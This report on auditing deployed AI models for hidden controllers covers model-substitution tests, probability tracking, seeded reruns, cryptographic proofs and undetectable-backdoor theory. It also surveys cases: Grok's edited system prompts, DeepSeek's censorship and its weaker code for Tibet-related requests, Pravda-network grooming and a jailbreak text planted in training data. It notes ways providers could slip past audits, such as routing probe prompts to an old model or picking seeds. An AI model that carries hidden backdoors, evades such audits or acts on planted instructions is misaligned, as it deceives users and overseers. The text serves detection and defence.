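### Swapping only some of the answers

A provider is harder to catch if it substitutes another model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this after first allowing for legitimate differences in settings such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. These settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute's answers remain unusual for the advertised model at every temperature. The test had a false positive rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental setups.

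A controller might need to swap far fewer. If Alder's model answers only questions about kettles, and these make up 1 in 1,000 requests, a random sample of 200 requests has an

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

chance of including even one. An auditor should therefore choose prompts on subjects that a likely principal cares about, as well as general ones.

An agent's choice of tools can identify the model behind it. *AgentProv* (2026) records how often a model picks each available tool in a set of test situations, then compares the pattern with that of a trusted copy. It detected when one model was substituted for another in all 630 pairs of models tested.

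### Watching for changes after the audit

An auditor who wants to know whether a model has changed since March can use the service's own answers from March as the reference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a very cheap way to do this. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. The numbers vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because the computer handles other customers' requests at the same time. The researchers therefore repeat the request and calculate

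S = (1 / n) × Σᵢ |average log-probability of token i before − average after|

where n is the number of different tokens returned. They use the same shuffling procedure to judge whether S is too large to be chance.

On 290 altered versions of five open models, this method had a ROC-AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, against $146 for the older test.

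Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Their method cannot tell whether a change comes from a planted backdoor or a new graphics chip. They had asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the companies knows what happened in those cases.

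The commercial monitoring was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. To avoid false alarms, it compared each day only with the day before and ignored all but large jumps, so a patient controller could have made many small changes undetected. An auditor could guard against this by comparing later measurements with those from the day of the audit.

LoRA adapters, the small add-ons described earlier, are harder to detect. After one training step on a small Qwen model, the adapter had changed the weights about 3,000 times less than full fine-tuning. A provider could also evade detection by recognising the request "x" and sending it to the old model. The method needs endpoints to supply probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, did so.

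### Resellers

A reseller between the customer and the developer could also switch the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where their answers come from. It identified 17 of them, used in 187 academic papers.

Researchers tested 24 endpoints from three reseller services, using software that sends set questions and matches the answers to known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check, and three more were unusually far from the official model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

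Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during the study, in case this changed the resellers' behaviour. They do not claim to know what the resellers intended. They treat a match with another model only as supporting evidence, because the fingerprinting can be wrong, and warn that a pass covers only the period of the test. Fifteen of the 17 services were run by individuals who gave no clear information about who they were, so an auditor who proved a substitution might still not know who was responsible.

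### Checking the computation

If the provider cooperates, an auditor can check more than the service's answers. The simplest check is to compare a hash of the provider's weights with a hash of the files the auditor examined. A match proves that the files are identical, but the provider could still use something else to answer customers.

Attestation by trusted hardware closes part of this gap. A chip with a protected area measures the software and weights loaded into it, then signs the measurement with its own key. The customer can check the signature against the manufacturer's records. Song points out that the customer must still trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract its secrets. The measurement must also include the system prompt, or the operator can change the prompt undetected.

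Another option is to rerun a sample of answers. This is harder than it sounds, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change a token and send the rest of the answer in another direction. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, solve this by checking one token at a time. The provider and the auditor share a seed, a number that fixes all the "random" choices in advance. For each possible token, the software calculates

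total = model's score + temperature × random number from the seed

and picks the token with the highest total. The auditor feeds the finished answer into a trusted copy of the model and calculates, at each position,

divergence = highest total − total of the token in the answer

Suppose a rival brand has the highest total, 9.1, but the answer names Alder, whose total is 4.3. The divergence is 4.8, whereas an honest provider's tokens normally have a divergence at or near zero. In the experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

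The number of tokens needed for a reliable verdict depends on the change and on what the auditor can see. These results come from different tests, so they give only a rough comparison:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Output tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers (Gao and colleagues) | Answers from the service and a trusted copy | About 250 short answers from each | Detected a median of 77.4% of alterations |
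| Tracking probabilities (Chauvin and colleagues) | Token probabilities | 20 single tokens | ROC-AUC of 0.915 |
| Rerunning with a shared seed (Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights, full prompt and seed | 300 tokens | ROC-AUC above 0.999 for heavily compressed weights |
| Comparing activations (Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights, full prompt and a record of the provider's activations | 2 tokens | ROC-AUC above 0.999 for heavily compressed weights |

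Detecting smaller changes by rerunning took up to a few thousand tokens, and a slight change in temperature was hard to detect at all when the two sides used different chips.

Comparing activations needs the least text, but Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of check proves only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. An Alder salesman could type the answer himself, and the provider could then run the advertised model over his words and record genuine activations. Rerunning the model with a shared seed would expose the salesman, because his words would rarely match those the model generates with that seed.

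An auditor who suspects a hidden controller should take two precautions. First, Karvonen and colleagues average the divergence over many tokens and cap the largest values, which suits faults that affect a whole answer but can hide a single altered brand name, so the auditor should also inspect the largest values individually. Second, the provider must not choose the seed alone. If an honest model names Alder in 9 of 40 answers, a provider that can try different seeds will need four or five attempts on average to get an answer naming Alder, and that answer will pass every check.

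### Proof without revealing the weights

Rerunning requires someone outside the company to hold the weights, which developers of closed models rarely allow. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. The main obstacle has been the computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one earlier system would need 23 days of preparation and then 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer.

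Song's system, from November 2026, reduces the computation needed by checking a random sample of the calculation. The provider first publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, to its weights, hidden prompts and rules for picking tokens. A proof then ties each answer to that commitment, so the provider can't advertise one prompt and run another. One proof took 450 seconds on a graphics chip for a very small model with 600 million weights. Song also had a computer check much of the mathematics behind the system's guarantees.

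The system guards against providers that cut corners to save money, but a hidden controller may not be trying to save money. At the standard settings, its guarantee covers only answers in which at least half of the calculation or half of the tokens break the rules. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would require about 6.6 times the resources for each proof. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has done the full calculation, and replacing one brand name with "Alder" would be such a change.

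| Check | What a pass shows | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The provider has the audited files | The provider, to use those files |
| Trusted hardware | The chip loaded the measured software and weights | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's security |
| Rerunning a sample | The sampled answers are what the model would have written | The auditor's copy, a fairly chosen seed and the provider's honesty about the remaining answers |
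| Song's proof | Most of the calculation matches the commitment | The cryptography, and whoever examined the committed model |

### A verified model can still have a backdoor

All these methods compare the service with a reference, so they can't reveal anything wrong with the reference itself. If the auditor misses the marmalade backdoor and records the hash of the model that contains it, every customer receives the audited model with a working backdoor. The hash still matches, the chip signs the right measurement, and the reruns match on every token.

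With an identity check, the audit's findings, including any mistakes, carry over to the service that customers use. The check works only if the audit report names the exact version examined, preferably by its hash. A proof that "Model 5" answered a question is of little use if the auditor examined a different version with the same name.

### Nate's purchasing assistants

The shopping app Nate allegedly had almost no AI behind it. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases on any shopping site. In April 2025 the US securities regulator sued him and prosecutors charged him with fraud. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the true automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

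These are allegations, and Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a 2026 law firm briefing, described both cases as still in their early stages, with a conference in the criminal case set for 5 November.

The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) describes how the app allegedly passed investors' tests. Before one investor put money in, one of its employees successfully bought something through the app. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses, so that staff could complete the investors' orders promptly. He had told another investor that an order took 10 seconds on average, although manual processing took much longer.

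A successful purchase showed only that a person or a program had bought the item. Palladino's investigators in New York had learned more by hiding two observers from her, and an investor could likewise have tested the service without the company knowing by ordering from an unfamiliar email address. Placing many orders at once in the middle of the night would also have helped reveal human workers, because a call centre slows down when it runs out of staff.

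A news report raised doubts about Nate's technology in June 2022. The most direct evidence in the complaint is a June 2021 message in which an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Prosecutors also allege that he restricted access to the dashboard showing this rate and called the figures a trade secret. Nate began using simple bots for some orders later in 2021, so a test that December might have given a different result from one in June.

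### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, presented itself as a place where only AI agents could post. Some of the agents seemed to found a religion and declare hostility to humanity, which drew worldwide attention. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to find out how much of this came from people.

Li's method relies on the software that most of the agents used, which wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which should make its timing less regular. Li measured this by

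variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 3.8, 4.2, 4.0 and 4.0 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation of about 0.04. One with gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 15.6 hours has the same average gap but a coefficient of about 1.7. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people. The remaining 29.9% were too ambiguous to classify.

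Irregular timing is weak evidence of a human operator. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still posting near the end of its data, counting comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine were irregular, but their typical gaps were under four minutes. One account had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do. Regular timing does not prove autonomy either, because a person can write posts in advance and schedule them.

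Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which the agents' owners had to reconnect them. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. Elsewhere, Li contradicts this by explaining a rise in regular accounts as the result of their needing no reconnection and resuming before the human operators did. The timing classes also were not significantly related to promotional language or to the characteristics of the accounts' owners. Li takes this to mean that the measures capture different things, but it could also mean that timing is a poor guide to human involvement.

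Timing was more useful for showing that accounts were working together. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments, almost entirely on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to comment this close together hundreds of times. Li attributes the accounts to a single operator but concedes that their comments were more varied than usual, which could mean there were several operators.

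The site's own records gave the clearest evidence that people could be involved. Li reports that the security company Wiz found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that the same security failure let people post as any agent. Neither discovery shows who wrote a particular post. To check whether the model would have written the same words, an investigator would need the agent's log, including the exact text the model received and the random seed.

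## What has been found in systems in public use, and who was behind it?

Outsiders have caught several public AI systems giving answers that served someone's interests, and have sometimes found how the answers were being steered. They have been much less successful at identifying who was responsible. Three of the best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Grok's system prompt, February and May 2025

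In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, users of the social network X found an instruction in the model's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* credits the screenshots of the instruction to a user known as Wyatt Walls.

xAI confirmed that the line was real, so the steering is not in doubt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone. He said that xAI removed the line once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved at any point. He also said that the employee, whom he didn't name, had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. His account may be accurate, but it came from the company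 whose owner the line protected, and outsiders had no way to check it.

For several hours on 14 May, Grok told users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the false claims appeared in answers to unrelated questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. IT-Online reported that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review of edits and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

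xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's explanation was that it had been instructed to accept the white genocide story as real and bring it up even when the question was about something else. That fits what users saw, but a model can invent instructions to explain its behaviour, so the article is right to treat this explanation as unreliable. Outsiders had the exact wording of the instruction in the February case, but in May they had only Grok's answers and the company's statement.

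The May edit was also unusually clumsy. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. The policy was open, since anyone could read the instruction by asking Grok for its prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported the complaints that followed.

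Users found that Grok 4, released that week, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The reasoning it displayed included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel".

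Willison looked for an instruction that would explain the search. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. Another user had asked the same question, and Grok had searched for its own earlier statements instead, then answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", Grok ran several general searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. He guessed that Grok, when asked for its own opinion, looked up Musk's because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. He thought this was probably unintended.

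xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to Willison (2025), it also told Grok not to search the web when users asked about its identity or preferences.

The evidence favours an accident. Someone who had secretly planted a loyalty to Musk would probably not have let Grok display the search to every user. But the lack of an instruction in the prompt does not rule out a planted loyalty, because the behaviour could have come from training. The published prompts were also incomplete. Willison noticed that the prompt line xAI had blamed for a series of antisemitic answers that month was missing from the history of its published prompts.

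*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* supports studying secret loyalties by citing a deployed model that "systematically" consulted one person's views. If this refers to Grok 4, "systematically" is too strong, because Willison and the Associated Press (*Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, The Star, 2025) both report that it happened sometimes. According to Forethought's summary of the paper, a secret loyalty must also be planted deliberately, and nobody has shown that anyone did this with Grok 4.

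### Censorship in Chinese models

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and journalists soon found that it avoided subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. This could have come from a filter in the company's app rather than from the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights, so researchers could test the model directly.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for computer code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Western models almost always agreed. R1's reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the code, sometimes after a remark that the group was sensitive, but the answer was then a one-line refusal. The researchers ran the raw model with no filter around it, so the refusal must have come from the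 weights.

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) extracted a list of forbidden subjects from a smaller model derived from DeepSeek's R1. The list included national leaders, socialism and the Communist Party, as well as subjects that many companies block, such as phishing. DeepSeek makes these smaller models by training existing ones on R1's answers, so the smaller model probably learned the restrictions from those answers.

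*R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor. V3 censored them much less often, and most of its outright refusals concerned the Tiananmen Square massacre. This could mean that DeepSeek added more censorship after V3, but the researchers had chosen the prompts because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would have looked less censored in the comparison.

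In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI is not neutral, and its announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But the figure is consistent with what independent researchers found.

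CAISI also found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Anyone could exploit this weakness, so it doesn't indicate a hidden controller. Not all Chinese models share it. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available attacks hijacked that model, released in June 2026.

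China's censorship policy is public, so the evidence about who is responsible is unusually good in one respect. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibits content that could undermine national unity. It is less clear how the censorship gets into each model. A developer could train a model to refuse certain questions, or the model could learn official views from Chinese text that was already censored.

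A difference between a model's answers in two languages can suggest deliberate steering, but it doesn't prove it. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Deliberate training aimed at Chinese users could produce that gap, but so could differences between the Chinese and English websites used as training data.

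### Does DeepSeek write worse code for Tibet?

CrowdStrike also tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that R1 agrees to write. The company's researchers wrote all the requests, so this was a controlled test and not an incident. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) still lists it as an "AI Incident" because such code could cause harm if someone used it.

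The researchers gave R1 50 programming tasks and varied the description of the customer in the system prompt in ways irrelevant to the programming, for example by adding "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 answers. Another AI model rated the security of the code. It agreed with a human rater 91% of the time on whether code was vulnerable, in a sample of 85 answers.

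CrowdStrike found that 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompts had no sensitive words. When the prompt asked for code for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds to "almost 50%". The company reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong.

In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a Uyghur community website with user accounts. R1 built one that worked but let anyone open the administrator's page. Its websites for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

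Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking results. A rough calculation supports the concern. Each description received 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so the Tibet figure represents 68 vulnerable programs. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, it represents about 48. Among 120 descriptions, one or two would show an increase that large by chance. Combining all the Tibet descriptions would give a much better test. CrowdStrike may have done this to get its significant results, but its report doesn't include the combined rates.

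A repeat of the experiment, reported by gersonkroiz in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, found no effect from the sensitive words. However, about 85% of the code was vulnerable even without them, which left little room for an increase. The researchers had no background in security and warned that their method might be at fault, partly because CrowdStrike had not published enough detail for them to copy its method.

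If the effect is real, it could be deliberate sabotage or a side effect of political training. CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to tell which, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and this may have affected the code it writes.

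The flaws themselves look more like a side effect than deliberate sabotage. In one Tibet example, R1 wrote passwords and other secrets directly into the program and produced invalid code. A spy would want a program that worked well enough for the victim to install it, ideally with a weakness nobody else would find. But someone who only wanted to give disfavoured groups bad software would not need to be so careful.

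A useful control would be an unpopular group with no special importance to Beijing. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State among the customers it described to R1, but its report gives no separate result for that group. If R1 also wrote worse code for the Islamic State, a general bias against unpopular customers would be a more likely explanation than a bias in favor of the party.

### The Pravda network and its millions of articles

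The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda in dozens of languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reported that one site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

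The evidence of intent is suggestive but indirect. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, points to a talk that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, gave to Russian officials in January 2025. It thinks his remarks about pushing Russian narratives foreshadowed the attack on chatbots. But one propagandist's speech doesn't establish what the network's operators intended. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the threat, because it sells a service that protects AI models from such campaigns.

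In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate from tests the next month. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, and only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the disinformation. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support a false claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

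All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only propaganda. The researchers think grooming would have produced citations on all sorts of subjects.

This is a good explanation of how the chatbots found the sites, but it does not rule out manipulation. A propagandist could look for a void and fill it, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. Their study was also smaller than its 416 answers suggest, because it asked the same 13 questions 32 times each.

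Three studies from the second half of 2026 looked at Russian and other hostile sources more broadly:

- The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about half the answers rebutted the claims. Another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from.
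- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that it had chosen because mainstream coverage was scarce.
- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election.

The headline figures range from 4% to 71%, largely because the studies counted different things:

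| Study | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Demos | Supported or amplified the foundation's claims | About 17% |
| GDI | Repeated a contested or false claim from a Kremlin-aligned site | 70% for Claude, 71% for Mistral |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian |

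GDI's figure shows how bad the results can be on an obscure subject, but it doesn't measure how often users encounter propaganda. The Latvian study is closer to what voters might ask, but its share of hostile sources may include some that an assistant cited in order to criticise them. That share also did not rise before the election, although one might expect a rise if a campaign had been driving it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues think the differences came mainly from how the assistants find their sources.

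None of these figures shows that the propaganda changed a model's weights. A link to a Pravda site shows that the chatbot found the page in a search. If an answer repeats a Pravda claim without a link, an auditor could ask again with web search switched off. A model that still repeats the claim probably learned it in training, though possibly from a source other than Pravda.

### A planted text that reached DeepSeek

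One person has apparently steered a major model through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that the security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. Users could then bypass the model's safety rules with that text. Pliny is known to be the author because he described what he had done. DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so outsiders cannot check how many copies of the text it contained or whether the text reached the model some other way.

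This happened to a product in public use, unlike researchers' attacks on their own test models. But Pliny was showing that it could be done, and there is no sign that he was secretly acting for anyone else.

### Who noticed, and why the beneficiary may not be the author

| Case | Who noticed first | What points to a responsible party | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Users who read the prompt | A cofounder's statement | Who the employee was, and whether anyone asked for the edit |
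| Grok, May 2025 | Users who got irrelevant answers | xAI's statement | Who made the edit, how and why |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Users who read its reasoning | Only Musk's ownership of xAI | Whether training encouraged the searches |
| Chinese censorship | Journalists and researchers | Chinese law | How it got into each model |
| DeepSeek's code | A security company | Nothing direct | Whether the effect is real, and whether anyone intended it |
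| Pravda network | A French government agency | The agency's investigation | Whether the articles changed any model's weights |
| Text in R1's training data | The person who planted it | His own account | How much of it R1 learned |

Ordinary users noticed all three Grok cases, mostly by reading text that xAI had left visible. Audits contributed more to the Chinese and Russian cases, where investigators already had a good idea which subjects to ask about. Nobody found any of these cases by recovering a trigger from the weights or comparing activations with a clean model. This may reflect which cases came to light rather than how well those methods work, because users are most likely to catch crude steering.

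The February line in Grok's prompt obviously helped Musk. To see how much this says about who wrote it, compare two explanations, that Musk ordered it and that an employee acted alone:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(this line | Musk ordered it) / P(this line | an employee acted alone)

The line's benefit to Musk makes a stranger with no interest in his reputation a less likely author, but it does little to show whether Musk ordered the line or an employee wrote it to protect him. Suppose those two explanations start out equally likely. If Musk would have ordered a line like this with a probability of 0.8, and an employee trying to protect him would have written one with a probability of 0.6, the odds become only 4 to 3 in favor of Musk having ordered it.

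Outputs that favour someone can also embarrass them. Uren recounts that in November 2025 Grok was producing claims that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus. An enemy of Musk would have had as much reason as an admirer to plant these claims, and a model trained to respect its owner could have produced them without anyone planning it.

People who already have a suspect tend to overlook these possibilities. Darin LaHood, a US congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said CrowdStrike's results showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal" to undermine American security. Uren thought LaHood's comments were not entirely justified on technical grounds, and CrowdStrike had said that deliberate sabotage was unlikely.

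The stronger evidence of who was responsible has come from the people involved. Pliny explained what he had done, and Anthropic had announced the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 in its system card. In the Nate case, prosecutors and regulators obtained the company's internal messages. For the two edits to Grok's prompt, the equivalent evidence would be xAI's record of which account made each change and who approved it.

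## Could a hidden controller be impossible to detect?

When no test finds a hidden controller, there may be none, or the tests may be too weak. The model may also have a backdoor that no practical test, current or future, could find.

### What "undetectable" means

Suppose that a test examines a model and reports either "tampered" or "honest". Its advantage over guessing is

advantage = |P(reports "tampered" for a tampered model) − P(reports "tampered" for an honest model)|

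A test that flags 90% of tampered models and 2% of untampered ones has an advantage of 0.88. A coin flip and a test that flags everything both have an advantage of 0.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. This rules out trying every possible input, because each extra bit doubles the number of inputs. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such fraction.

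"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a party who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The assumptions, which nobody has proved, are that certain mathematical problems, including some that modern encryption relies on, are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

Many papers call a backdoor undetectable when existing defences have only failed to find it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports that defences that inspect the weights missed its backdoor, but acknowledges that it has no full proof of undetectability for modern networks, because nobody has worked out a formula for how trained weights are distributed. A better defence might still find that backdoor.

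The 2022 proof covers any classifier if the auditor can only query it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that when the auditor can read the weights, the proof applies only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, which excludes ordinary pretrained models.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger result for some networks with many layers, where even a test with unlimited computing time would do almost no better than guessing at detecting a backdoor. The proof requires that the first layer be random and stay fixed during training, and that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. They also describe an earlier extension to language models as far from practical.

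### A game between an attacker and a defender

An auditor who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor might still be able to tell when someone is using the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions that output 0 or 1, and both players know which class of functions is allowed.

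1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an original function and how often each input occurs in ordinary use.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but may differ on at most a small share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger.

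The defender sees the complete function and the input, and can also try the function on random ordinary inputs. The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored version. Guessing wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable if some strategy almost always wins.

The trigger has to be chosen at random, because otherwise the attacker could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either of them the original. This rule favours the defender, because a real controller can choose the trigger. But the attacker here chooses the honest model, which a real controller usually can't do.

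### Why the class of functions matters

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely questions, and each function in a very simple class answers "Alder" to exactly one of them and "other" to the rest. The attacker picks the function that answers "Alder" to question 7, and the randomly chosen trigger is question 500. The backdoored function must answer "Alder" to question 500, so it must answer "other" to question 7. The two functions therefore differ on 2 of the 1,024 questions.

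The defender can reject whenever the answer is "Alder". This strategy fails only if question 7 is picked at random, so it wins 1,023 games out of 1,024.

Now suppose the class contains every possible list of 1,024 answers. The attacker chooses a list at random, waits for the trigger, and flips only the answer to the trigger. The result is also a random list, so the defender can't distinguish it from the original and can only guess.

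The VC dimension measures this difference in richness. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class includes every possible combination of answers. It is 1 for the simple class, because no function in it answers "Alder" twice, and 1,024 for the rich one. Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing time,

best chance of winning ≈ 1 − c × VC dimension × ε

where c stands for a constant factor, and the chance never falls below one half. VC dimension × ε is about 0.002 for the simple class and 1 for the rich one.

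The defender's general strategy is to relearn the suspect function from its answers to a small random sample of inputs, then use the relearned version to predict its answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer.

Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000 and the VC dimension is 10. A sample of about 2,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one that the attacker changed, so most of the votes come from clean samples. With enough votes, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which trains a clean model to copy a suspect one and then looks for mismatches, uses a similar idea.

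The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which did the work, says in its summary, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, the guarantee would therefore apply only if the backdoor changed far fewer than 1 in 8 billion answers. A backdoor triggered by a long random password could be that rare, but one that made the model favor Alder in every tenth conversation about kettles would change too many answers. ARC adds that this kind of bound is notoriously weak for neural networks, so relearning may work better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

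### Learning and defending

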